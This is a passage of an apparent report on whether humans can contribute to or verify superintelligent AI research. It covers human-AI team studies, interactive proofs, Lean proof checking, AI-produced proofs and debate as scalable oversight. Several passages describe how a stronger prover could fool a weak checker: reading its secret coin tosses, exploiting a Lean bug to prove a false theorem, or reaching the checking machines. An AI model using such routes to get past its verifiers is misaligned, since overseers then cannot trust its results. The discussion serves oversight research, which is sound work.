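Experiments can make the comparison that tournaments don't. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI did alone and together. The experiments, which appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, gave 370 comparisons. The paper expresses each as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

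On average, human–AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). An employer who cared only about the result would therefore have done better, on average, to use the stronger partner alone.

The average combines very different results, depending on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. Working together improved on the people's results when the people were better (g = 0.46), but fell short of the AI's results when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

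Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one experiment, which had the same interface and pool of participants and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on both. On classifying pictures of birds, people alone got 81 per cent right and people working with the AI got 90. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55 per cent right and people working with the AI got 69, which was worse than the AI alone. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the whole analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

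Explaining the AI's advice or stating its confidence made no significant difference to how well the teams did, but the type of task did. Teams did worse than the better partner working alone when they chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), and somewhat better when they created something, such as text or images (g = 0.19). The second figure is based on only 34 comparisons and is not significantly different from zero, although the difference between the two types of task is significant. Scientific research includes both types, since scientists have to create hypotheses and choose among them.

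The analysis covered only tasks that a human and an AI could each do alone, which excludes laboratory work where people do the physical steps. Its participants included doctors, students and people doing online piecework. Few of the experiments resembled a long research project, and most tested AI that was much weaker than today's. Chen and colleagues' finding that experienced researchers' ideas gave AI agents no advantage is consistent with the analysis. But those agents were free to abandon the ideas, so the study did not test what happens when people have the final say.

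### When to overrule the machine

A little arithmetic shows why a weaker partner with the final say so easily makes things worse. Suppose a machine and a human scientist both answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The machine is right 95 per cent of the time and the human 70 per cent, and their errors are independent, so the human is no more likely to be wrong on the questions that the machine gets wrong. On average:

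- both are right on 665 questions
- only the machine is right on 285
- only the human is right on 35
- both are wrong on 15.

The human and the machine disagree on 320 of the 1,000 questions, and the human is right on 35 of those. A scientist who always took the machine's answer would get 950 right. One who tossed a coin whenever they disagreed would get 825 right on average. A perfect rule for choosing between the two answers would get 985 right, because it would fail only when both were wrong. With that rule, the human could remove 35 of the machine's 50 errors, or 70 per cent, without getting any better at answering the questions.

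It is hard to identify the 35 questions on which the scientist should overrule the machine. Each correct override gains a point and each mistaken one loses a point, so even a scientist who caught all 35 errors would do net harm by also overruling the machine on more than 35 of the 285 questions where only the machine was right. To avoid this, the scientist would have to defer at least 250 times while believing the machine to be wrong. A general feeling of confidence is not enough to identify the 35, since a scientist may feel confident about most of the 320 questions.

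The scientist needs some sign that this case is different. For example, the scientist might know that a freezer failed over the weekend and spoiled the samples, while nobody has told the machine. The scientist could simply tell the machine, which could then correct its own answer. This would still be a contribution, but of information rather than superior judgement.

By the same calculation, if the partners' errors were independent, a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have given about 88 per cent accuracy in the hotel review experiment and 95 per cent in the bird experiment. The bird teams gained 9 of the 14 percentage points available above the better partner's score. The hotel teams could have gained about 15 points but scored 4 points below the better partner.

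As the machine improves, there is less to gain from overriding it. If the machine in the example were right 99.9 per cent of the time, the human would be right in only about one disagreement in 430, and a perfect rule for when to override the machine would add just 0.07 percentage points to accuracy. The gain also depends on how independent their errors are. The human will catch fewer of the machine's errors if both find the same questions hard, but could catch nearly all of them if the machine's blind spots are on questions that people find easy. A person's best chance of helping a superintelligence would therefore be to learn where its blind spots are, if it has any. But a machine that could predict its own blind spots could ask for help when it needed it, and the person would not have to decide when to step in.

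### Does comparative advantage save the weaker partner?

The principle of comparative advantage is economists' standard reply to the worry that a machine might be better at everything. It holds that two parties can both gain by dividing up the work even if one is better at all of it, provided they differ in how much of one task each must give up to do another.

Suppose a superintelligence can design 20 experiments or check 100 datasets in an hour, while a human scientist can check 10 datasets and would design almost no useful experiments. The machine could check those 10 datasets in six minutes, but if the scientist checks them, it can use that time to design two more experiments. Together they get more done than the machine would alone, even though the scientist is worse at both tasks.

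This is a good argument for employing the scientist when the machine's time is scarce. In this report's terms the scientist could even be a collaborator, since some results would come later without the help. But it is no evidence that the scientist improves any given result. The machine would have checked the same datasets at least as well, and the scientist adds nothing to the design of the two extra experiments. In a correspondence game, where the engine has days to choose each move, saving it six minutes would help very little.

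The gain also depends on the price of machine time. The scientist's hour saves six minutes of machine time, so an employer who can rent more of it has no reason to pay more for that hour than those six minutes would cost. If the machine needed seven minutes to explain the task to the scientist and correct the results, the employer would be better off without the scientist, even if the scientist worked for free. Comparative advantage guarantees a useful division of labour only if handing over the work takes less machine time than it saves.

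### Cyborg periods and Tao's forecast

If people can help machines that are somewhat better than them, but not machines that are much better, the partnership should be temporary. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues divide progress in a field into three periods. In the first, people outperform AI. In the second, the "cyborg period", people and AI together outperform either alone. In the third, AI does as well without people as with them. Different fields go through these periods at different times, so people might contribute nothing in one part of a science while remaining essential in another.

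In chess the cyborg period seems to have lasted about two decades, at least in slow games. It had begun by the freestyle tournaments of 2005, and perhaps by the first advanced chess events in 1998. In 2017 Edwards was still finding moves that engines had missed, and he dates the big change to the early 2020s. If his manoeuvres against Osipov really were beyond any engine, the period may not be quite over. It probably ended sooner in faster games, where a person has less time to investigate. People still benefit from engines, and grandmasters have since learned new concepts from one, but they were learning from the engine without contributing to its play.

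In March 2026 Terence Tao predicted that human-AI hybrids would dominate mathematics "for a lot longer". He was answering the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had asked when AI would do almost all of the work in the field (*Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery*, 2026). Tao thought AI was very good at some things and terrible at others, and that replacing people altogether would take further breakthroughs. He also doubted that a fully autonomous, one-shot approach was right for problems like the Riemann hypothesis, and could more easily imagine smart people solving such a problem with extremely powerful AI tools.

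Eight months later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in roughly the way Tao had imagined. He was right about who would do it but had not expected it so soon. Claude's August result, which owed almost nothing to Sumner's mathematics, and OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis fit his forecast less well. Eight months is also too short to test a prediction of "a lot longer". Hybrids still did some of the best work in mathematics in 2026, but that doesn't show that the cyborg period will last as long as it did in chess.

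Another reason for Tao's optimism was that researchers take up new problems once machines can handle the old ones. Nineteenth-century mathematicians spent much of their time solving differential equations that software now solves in minutes. Sequencing one organism's genome was once enough work for a doctorate, and now that a laboratory will do it for about $1,000, geneticists can study whole ecosystems. Tao expected AI to take over much of mathematicians' current work within a decade, and mathematicians to find that this had not been the most important part of what they do.

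This describes what happened with calculators and gene sequencers well, because each machine could do one job and people still had to do the next. It also describes the AI of March 2026 fairly well, since Tao was talking about systems with serious weaknesses. But a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at nearly every kind of intellectual work, including most of the new work they moved on to.

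## Can people check a proof they could not have found?

A person with nothing to add to a superintelligence's research might still be able to verify it, that is, establish that a result is correct, whether or not they understand why. In mathematics, the checker can be much weaker than whoever found the proof. In 2026, mathematicians accepted some proofs that no person had read in full.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

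To find two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to make 8,051, most people would have to try one divisor after another. But anyone who is told that the answer is 83 and 97 can confirm it in a minute by multiplying. This check works whether the answer came from a genius, a machine or a lucky guess, and even if the source is dishonest.

In computer science, NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a short piece of evidence can prove every "yes". For example, a completed grid proves that a sudoku has a solution. A "no" can be harder to prove. Someone who claims that a very large sudoku has no solution has no grid to show, and the checker may not have time to try every way of filling it in.

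### Questioning a stronger prover

An interactive proof is a procedure that lets a weak checker test a claim by questioning a far stronger prover it does not trust. The checker chooses its questions at random so that the prover can't prepare for them.

Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised a standard example in the 1980s. It uses graphs, which are sets of dots with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the dots of one would turn it into the other. A ring of six dots and a pair of separate triangles both have six dots and six lines, but they are not isomorphic, because only the ring is in one piece.

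With thousands of dots, the difference may be much harder to see. To prove that two graphs are isomorphic, the prover can simply hand over the renaming. To prove that they are not, it would seem to have to rule out every renaming. There are 720 of these for six dots, and for 1,000 dots the number of renamings has 2,568 digits. The protocol avoids all this work for the checker:

1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
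2. The checker renames that graph's dots at random and shows the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to name the graph that the checker started with.

If the graphs are different, the shuffled copy matches only one of them, and a strong enough prover will always answer correctly. If the prover's claim that they differ is false, the copy could equally well have come from either graph, so the prover can only guess, however intelligent it is. It then passes each round with probability one half, and its chance of passing 20 rounds is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

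The checker ends up almost certain that the graphs differ but does not know where. It already knew the right answer to all 20 questions, so it learned only that the prover could answer them correctly.

This protocol works only if the coin tosses stay secret. A superintelligence that could read the checker's notes could pass every round with a false claim. Other protocols let the prover see the tosses afterwards, but the prover still must not be able to predict them.

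In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that two classes of questions, IP and PSPACE, are the same. IP contains the questions for which a fast checker can confirm a "yes" by questioning an all-powerful prover. PSPACE contains those that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needed longer than the age of the universe. One example is whether White can force a win within 200 moves from a given chess position. So, in principle, a prover could make a correspondence chess player practically certain that White can, without revealing a single winning move.

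The method behind the theorem turns the claim into algebra. Suppose the prover claims that the values of a polynomial in 100 variables add up to K over all combinations of 0s and 1s. There are about 10³⁰ combinations, too many for the checker to add up. So the checker asks for a polynomial s(x) in the first variable alone, which the prover should get by summing over the other 99. The checker confirms that s(0) + s(1) = K, picks a random whole number r between one and a billion, and asks the prover to justify the value s(r) in the same way, with the first variable fixed at r. After 100 rounds every variable has a fixed value, and the checker can evaluate the original polynomial once at those values and compare the result with the value from the prover's last polynomial.

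If K is wrong, the prover has to send a wrong polynomial to pass the first test. When no variable appears to a higher power than 3, the wrong polynomial agrees with the right one at no more than three points. It therefore almost certainly gives a wrong value at r, and the prover then has another false claim to defend. Over all 100 rounds, the prover's chance of avoiding detection is at most 300 in a billion. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed this method for sums, and Shamir extended it to every problem in PSPACE.

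The theorem assumes a prover that can answer any question. A real superintelligence would have limited computing power, and might find an answer without having enough to carry out the conversation that proves it. The claim must also be mathematically precise, although some researchers hope that debate between AI systems can do something similar for claims that are not. Most theorems can be checked more simply, because even with every step written out, the proof is short enough for a computer to read the whole thing.

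### How a proof assistant works

Lean is the proof assistant that mathematicians used for most of the big results of 2026. Leonardo de Moura developed its first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). A person or an AI states a theorem in Lean's formal language and then writes a proof, which they can find by any method, including programs that fill in routine steps. But the finished proof has to be a complete chain of elementary steps, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms.

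Mathematicians therefore need to trust the kernel but not the author. Lean has had bugs, like any software. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), some checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, and Lean specialists used two of these checkers on the Riemann hypothesis.

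The kernel confirms only that the proof establishes the statement in the file, so a person still has to check that this is the theorem they wanted. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Someone who forgot the word "positive" would soon notice, because 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ would be a counterexample and nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, there would be no cases to check, and Lean would accept a short and worthless proof.

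People also have to check the definitions. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives zero. These conventions are convenient for programmers, but a theorem that relies on them may look familiar but mean something else. Definitions also build on other definitions, so a careful reader may have to check many layers of them.

Finally, people need to know what the author assumed. Lean normally relies on three axioms. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, another lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection, and the third makes equivalent objects equal once they are grouped together. An author can add more axioms, or write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and the rest of the file will still compile. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on and show whether it relies on a "sorry".

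A fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows why this list matters. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a Lean function that extracts part of a text. On one strange input, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, while the faster compiled version gave the whole text. The company used both results to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Fermat's Last Theorem did too, and Lean displayed blue ticks beside it.

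The proof made Lean trust the compiled code, so the kernel was not at fault. Lean recorded this as an extra axiom, and anyone who listed the proof's axioms would have seen four instead of three. Lean's developers finished fixing the mismatch five days after the company reported it.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, and Wiles took a year to repair it, partly with Richard Taylor's help. The published proof was 129 pages long and relied on a great deal of earlier work. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began leading an effort to translate a modern version of the proof into Lean. He had £1 million for five years and had promised his funder only to reduce the theorem to results known by the 1980s.

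Claude completed a formal proof in August 2026, after 11 days, and Anthropic published it in September. The company's first attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They did better with Prove2Me, a platform that records which theorems depend on which others. An agent could prove one theorem by assuming that the theorems it depended on were true, while other agents worked on those.

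The proof has about 13 million lines, over five times as many as Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, it contains 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas. People wrote only one line of the Lean code, the statement of the goal. They sometimes suggested priorities, such as proving a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon.

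The agents usually checked that a statement was true before trying to prove it. On the last day, a reviewing agent approved a false lemma, and another agent found a counterexample by computing a case the reviewer had only argued about. Mistakes like this could waste time, but they could not get into the finished proof, because the kernel would reject any proof of a false lemma.

When Prove2Me marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, Claude warned readers not to call it formalized yet. The platform had checked each theorem only against the statements it depended on, so two theorems could in principle have relied on each other. The team therefore recompiled every theorem outside the platform, then built the whole proof as a single Lean project. The build would have failed if the proof used any axiom beyond the usual three.

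Two outside tools then checked the files. Comparator confirmed that the theorem matched a reference statement written using only Mathlib, and rechecked the whole proof with Lean's kernel. Nanoda, a separate version of the kernel written in Rust, also accepted everything.

In *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, Buzzard reports that he compiled the code himself and ran comparator on it successfully. On a machine with 96 cores, this took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he also looked for cheating by asking an AI agent to flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He inspected the roughly 100 lines it found, and they only defined a shortcut for writing proofs.

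He concluded that mathematicians learned "essentially nothing" about the theorem from the work. He had already been 99.9 per cent sure of the original proof, and the new one follows the early literature on it. But he was excited by what the formalization showed about AI. If Claude could formalize thousands of pages of mathematics in 11 days, machines could soon check new research as people produced it, and expose papers that rely on results "known to the experts" but never properly written down.

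This proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is evidence that people can check an argument far too long for them to read. To accept the theorem, a sceptic has to read a one-line statement, look at a list of three axioms, and trust that several independent programs do not share a bug. People had already found this proof, though, so it is not a case of checking one they could not have found.

The statement is unusually easy to read because it needs only whole numbers, addition and powers. The intermediate theorems need more care, because the agents named some results in the files after Ribet, Wiles and Mazur but proved only the special cases they needed. The documentation warns against citing these as the general theorems. The final result is still safe, because it uses Mathlib's ordinary definitions and the kernel would have rejected the proof if a case were missing. But a mathematician who used "Ribet's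 theorem" from the files without reading its statement could be misled.

### Which Navier–Stokes problem did AI solve?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. Mathematicians have wondered for about 90 years whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time (a "blowup"). The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer.

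The institute's official description, by Charles Fefferman, allows four answers. Statements A and B are that a smooth flow with no outside force always stays smooth, in infinite space for A and in a periodic box for B, where fluid that leaves through one side comes back through the opposite one. Statements C and D are that flows can break down in these two settings, possibly with a smooth outside force pushing the fluid.

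A and C could therefore both be true. A fluid might always stay smooth when left undisturbed, yet blow up under a carefully chosen force.

In September 2026 OpenAI proved C and D. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents reached the proof some 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean. The theorem in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* is that, for any positive viscosity (a fluid's internal friction), there is a smooth force that acts only in a limited region and for a limited time, and makes a fluid at rest reach unbounded speed while its total kinetic energy stays bounded.

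The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward and becomes longer relative to its width. Whenever the time remaining falls a hundredfold, the vortex's width and height shrink about tenfold, so its volume shrinks about a thousandfold. Its speed rises about tenfold. Kinetic energy depends on mass times speed squared, so the vortex's energy falls about tenfold even as its speed heads towards infinity.

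The word "smooth" in the theorem is essential. For any incompressible flow, one can find the force that would produce it by putting the flow into the equations and seeing what is left over. Finding a blowup is therefore trivial if the force may also become infinite. The hard part was finding one where the huge terms cancel and leave a force that stays smooth. If the Lean statement had left out this condition, the kernel would have accepted a correct but almost worthless proof.

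The Clay Mathematics Institute wrote on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Officially it had, since C was one of the accepted answers. But nobody had yet settled whether a fluid can blow up without a push, which many people would take to be the question.

Similar distinctions apply to the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity. Before 2026, Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou had proved a blowup with no outside force, but inside a cylinder with a solid wall. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) points out that the wall is part of their theorem, so a result in open space answers a different version of the problem. In September, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, released a proof of blowup for a fluid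 with no walls and a smooth outside force. OpenAI announced a proof with no outside force the same day. In November, *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations* (2026) constructed a blowup with no outside force in a periodic box.

Alpöge and Buckmaster returned to Navier–Stokes on 20 November with a 79-page paper on a blowup with no outside force. Understanding AI called this stronger than OpenAI's result, and it is, because zero counts as a smooth force, so a blowup without an outside force is one of the breakdowns that C or D allows. OpenAI's fluid starts at rest and needs an outside force, while Alpöge and Buckmaster's has to be moving at the start, since a fluid at rest with no force on it would stay at rest.

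A key step of the new proof depends on a file of numerical data that was not released with the paper. The file was still missing in late November, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, so other people could not yet check the whole argument.

| Equations | Outside force | Blowup result |
|---|---|---|
| Euler, with a wall | None | Chen and Hou, before 2026 |
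| Euler, no walls | Smooth | Alpöge and Buckmaster, September 2026 |
| Euler, no walls | None | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| Navier–Stokes | Smooth | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| Navier–Stokes | None | Alpöge and Buckmaster, November 2026; data for a key step not yet released |

If the November proof is correct, at least one of A and B is false, and an undisturbed fluid can blow up. Both statements remain open until other people can check the proof. Engineers could not learn from either Navier–Stokes result how common such flows are, because each concerns flows that mathematicians or machines constructed for the purpose.

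The same kind of detail was at issue in a dispute about another Clay problem, on the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that the pure form of the theory exists, and described this as part of the prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University objected that the official description explicitly excludes this kind of existence proof. Roughly, such a proof shows that a series of approximations has some limit, but not that the limit has the properties physicists need, such as a mass gap, which means that the lightest particle has a mass above zero. Woit's objection would stand even if every line of the Lean code were correct. To raise it, he needed to know the official problem and what kind of theorem OpenAI had proved, but he did not need to be able to find the proof.

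### When the prover is a superintelligence

If the axioms are consistent and the kernel is sound, even a superintelligence could not get a false theorem past the kernel, because no valid proof of it exists. But greater intelligence might well help a prover find a flaw in the software. Trail of Bits found its bug with GPT-5.6 while trying out a new way to review code. When a reader of Computational Complexity asked how far to trust Lean, another replied that bugs seem to matter only in examples designed to exploit them, and that a wrongly coded statement is a more likely problem. A third reader thought an unchecked swarm of AI agents might exploit a bug. It therefore makes sense to run several independent checkers on machines that the prover cannot reach.

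The theorem's statement is harder to check than its proof. People can write the statement themselves when the question is an old one, as they did for Fermat's Last Theorem. But a superintelligence might develop new mathematics with thousands of definitions and state a theorem that depends on them. The kernel could confirm the proof even if nobody could tell whether the theorem was deep, trivial or vacuous.

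People could still ask the machine to use its new theory to prove something they can state in their own terms. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem already works this way on a small scale, because its unusual intermediate definitions lead to a statement any mathematician can read. A theory that settled many old questions would earn some trust, even from people who could not follow its definitions. If a theory had no consequences people could state, they would have no comparable way to judge what the machine had proved.

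## Can people check scientific claims that have no formal proof?

Lean can check a proof because the file contains everything needed to check it. Most scientific claims can't be checked this way. A claim that a drug protects eyesight, for example, depends on cells, patients, measurements and somebody's judgement about which measurements to trust, and no program can check all of that and confirm that the drug works. When such a claim is wrong, people may not find out for years.

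Even a superintelligence would need evidence from the physical world. In an October post collected by Planet Musings (2026), the physicist Matt Strassler imagines an AI that invents seven new theories of quantum gravity. The mathematics of all seven might be faultless, but only experiments could show which, if any, describes our universe.

It is also not enough for a theory to fit the known facts. Terence Tao told Patel about Johannes Kepler's early theory of the solar system, which was beautiful and matched the data well but was wrong. Astronomers knew of six planets, so there were five gaps between the orbits, and there are exactly five Platonic solids (regular shapes such as the cube). Kepler noticed that these solids, placed one inside another, gave roughly the right sizes for the orbits.

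### Weather forecasts and storm drains

In *Headlines and inside stories*, a guest post on Tao's blog, the climate scientist Tapio Schneider (2026) argues that people can trust predictions they don't understand if they can check them quickly. Anyone can compare an AI weather model's forecast with the next day's weather, every day, even if the model is a black box. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, doesn't explain its answers either, but researchers trust it because they can compare its predictions with structures that laboratories have measured.

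The problem comes when people have to act on a prediction before they can check it. Engineers can flight-test an aircraft only after they have built it. A city that expects heavier rain has to build its storm drains now, though the storms that will test them may not come for decades. Schneider thinks trust in these cases has to come from an auditable chain of causes leading from the inputs to the prediction. To predict the lift on a wing, for example, engineers start from its shape and solve the Navier–Stokes equations numerically. They can test each link in the chain separately, and they know roughly where it stops being valid.

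Schneider also uses these equations to show that a formal proof may establish little about the physical world. OpenAI proved that a fluid obeying them can reach infinite speed, but no real fluid does. The equations stop applying once the energy is concentrated at very small scales, where the fluid's compressibility and its individual molecules start to matter. Engineers can therefore learn little about the turbulence around a wing from a theorem about blowup, even if Lean has checked every line of the proof.

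This kind of trust doesn't require anyone to understand the whole chain, so people could also trust a much more intelligent machine this way, as long as it built its predictions from links that they can test. But a superintelligence might predict rainfall better without any such chain. The city would then have to choose between a prediction it could audit and one that was probably more accurate. Schneider's argument supports choosing the one it could audit, though the city might then build drains of the wrong size.

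### Testing a theory that nobody follows

People can test a theory they don't understand by checking its predictions. Suppose a superintelligence has a theory of ageing that no biologist can follow, and uses it to predict which drug in each of 20 pairs will keep mice alive longer. The biologists seal the predictions before the experiment, so that nobody can adjust the theory to fit the results. A laboratory that the superintelligence doesn't control then treats the mice without knowing the predictions. If the theory were worthless, the chance of all 20 predictions being right would be about one in a million, the same as a cheating prover's chance of passing 20 rounds of the interactive proof about graphs.

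The biologists should also ask how well the best existing theory would have done. If ordinary pharmacology makes the same prediction for 18 of the pairs, the new theory did better on only two, which could happen by luck one time in four. A better experiment would use only pairs for which the two theories make different predictions.

Even then, the biologists would know less than the checker in an interactive proof, because a false theory can pass every test people have tried and still fail under conditions they haven't tested. Newton's theory of gravity did extremely well for more than 150 years before astronomers found that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than the theory predicts. Twenty successes with mice would be good evidence about similar drugs in mice, but weaker evidence about people.

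Comparing a theory with its best rival too early can also mislead people. Patel points out in introducing the interview with Tao that Copernicus's model, in which planets move in circles around the sun, was less accurate than Ptolemy's model with the Earth at the centre. A judge who went only by accuracy would have kept Ptolemy's. Patel adds that correct ideas can take decades or even millennia to verify. This matters more to someone who wants to know which theory is true than to someone who only wants good predictions.

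Medicine already relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. Tao suggested that before taking an AI-derived cancer cure, patients would want to know that a human expert understood it. In *Terrence Tao does not understand cancer medicine*, a physician replies that every patient would take the drug if it had succeeded in a phase 3 trial, a large study that compares a treatment with an alternative. Doctors still debate how docetaxel works against prostate cancer, and no theory explains why ibrutinib works in some cancers and not others. Patients accept the anaesthetic sevoflurane for surgery, although nobody knows how it makes them unconscious.

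The physician is right that a good trial can justify using a drug without an explanation of how it works. But the old drugs are imperfect precedents for a superintelligence's inventions. According to Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem*, doctors have used the diabetes drug metformin for over 70 years without fully understanding its mechanism, and it came out of a long series of human experiments that began with herbal medicine. People therefore had evidence about it besides the final trials. With an entirely new kind of molecule, the trials might have to provide nearly all the evidence.

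When a machine makes many claims at once, people can test a random sample to estimate how many are right. One of Google DeepMind's models predicted more than two million new crystal structures, of which the company considered about 380,000 promising enough to try making. If chemists chose 60 of these at random and could make every one, they could be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of the 380,000 could be made. A sample of 60 would also be enough for a list of ten million. But the sample would not show which of the untested structures would fail.

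Two chemists at the University of California, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, examined a random sample of these structures without making them. According to enikos.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of a BBC report, they found that many were small variations on known materials. Google DeepMind replied that even small changes in a material can lead to important technology. Making the crystals would not have settled this disagreement, because the two sides differed over which materials counted as discoveries.

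### Claims that experiments reach too late

Claims about rare events are hard to test at any level of intelligence. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. A trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 26 per cent chance of including at least one case. To have a 95 per cent chance, the researchers would need about 30,000 people, and they would still have to work out that the drug caused the liver failure.

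The storm drains raise the same difficulty. Suppose a machine predicts that a storm that used to come once a century on average will now come once every 50 years. If the machine is right, there is a 55 per cent chance that the city will see no such storm in the next 30 years. If it is wrong and nothing has changed, the chance is 74 per cent. So 30 years without such a storm would hardly show whether the machine was right, and by then the drains would be old.

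Some tests can't be undone. If a machine claimed that a modified mosquito could safely replace the wild kind, a full test would mean releasing it. People could start with mosquitoes in cages or on an island, but the results would help only if the small population behaved like the large one.

A superintelligence might be able to suggest quicker tests. People could ask it for a prediction that its theory and the best rival disagree about, and that a laboratory could check within a week. For example, a theory of ageing might predict a change in cells long before any mouse dies. But people would then have to trust that the change in cells really does predict lifespan, which adds another link to the kind of chain Schneider describes.

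### More hypotheses than anyone can test

In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, Tao says people can now generate thousands of theories about a scientific problem, and that the bottleneck is verifying and evaluating them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise says the biggest question scientific agents raise for policymakers and funders is how to validate AI-generated ideas.

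A laboratory that can run ten experiments a month will still run only ten if AI suggests 100 ideas a month instead of ten. Its backlog will grow by 90 ideas a month unless it has a good way to discard most of them.

Positive results also become less trustworthy when a machine proposes many hypotheses and few are true. Suppose it proposes 1,000, of which ten are true. An experiment detects a true hypothesis 80 per cent of the time and wrongly confirms a false one 5 per cent of the time. On average, testing all 1,000 will confirm eight true hypotheses and about 50 false ones, so only 14 per cent of the confirmed hypotheses will be true. If a second laboratory independently repeats the experiment on those 58, about six true hypotheses and two or three false ones will pass, which raises the share to 72 per cent. Most of the work is in the first round, which tests 1,000 hypotheses rather than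 58.

The machine could reduce this cost by proposing fewer and better hypotheses, or by ranking them. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) suggests choosing what to investigate by its plausibility, its cost and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. On this view, a cheap experiment is still a poor use of a laboratory if everyone already expects its result. Google's Co-Scientist, a system in which AI agents debate and rank biomedical hypotheses, still left experts to choose which ones to test in the laboratory. If a superintelligence were much better at choosing, people would probably let it choose. They would then have good evidence about the hypotheses they tested, but would have to trust the machine's judgment that the rest were not worth testing.

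AI Snake Oil's *Could AI slow science?* goes further and argues that speeding up the production of research may make things worse, like adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at a toll booth. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while by the essay's measures progress stayed constant or slowed. This is a fair objection to counting papers or hypotheses as discoveries. It is less convincing against a machine that could also reduce the delay itself, by designing better experiments or robots to run them. Some experiments would still take years however good the robots were, such as testing whether a drug helps people live ten years longer.

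### Letting two machines argue

When an experiment would come too late, people might still be able to judge the arguments for a claim. Debate is one of the main proposals for scalable oversight, methods that let weaker judges supervise stronger AI systems. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two strong systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, who may be a person, decides which one has won.

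Suppose system A claims that the heaviest storms in a city will bring 30 per cent more rain by 2060, and supports this with an argument of 1,000 steps, more than the judge has time to check. System B, which wins if the judge rejects the claim, looks for the weakest step. A divides its argument into ten parts, and B chooses one to dispute. A then divides that part into ten, and so on. After three rounds, the dispute is about a single step, such as whether somebody moved a rain gauge in 1987. The judge looks this up, and the ruling on that step decides the debate.

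The judge could not have found the bad step, but only has to recognise it once B points it out. A mathematician writing on Planet Musings describes a similar hope, in which one superintelligent system raises an objection that no person would have thought of, and a person can see that the other system has no answer to it. Debate could also help with Schneider's chains. People could never test every link in a long chain, but they could test the one that a hostile expert chose.

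Irving and colleagues supported the idea with a theorem, which *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises. If both debaters play optimally, a judge limited to fast computations can get correct answers to any question in PSPACE, the same class of questions that a fast checker can settle by an interactive proof. In chess, for example, a judge can find out whether White can force a win within 200 moves by asking one debater to play White and the other Black. If both play perfectly, White wins within 200 moves exactly when the claim is true. The judge needs only to know the rules and watch one game, although the number of possible games is astronomical.

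The theorem is less reassuring about real debaters, because perfect play could require far more computing power than even a superintelligence would have. Later theoretical work, also summarised in *The Oversight Game*, found forms of debate that require only a feasible amount of computation from the debaters and the judge. All of these results assume that the judge rules correctly on the last step. A person can check whether a position is checkmate or where a rain gauge is, but may not be able to settle a disagreement that depends on a concept only the machines understand.

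### Arguments too tangled to refute

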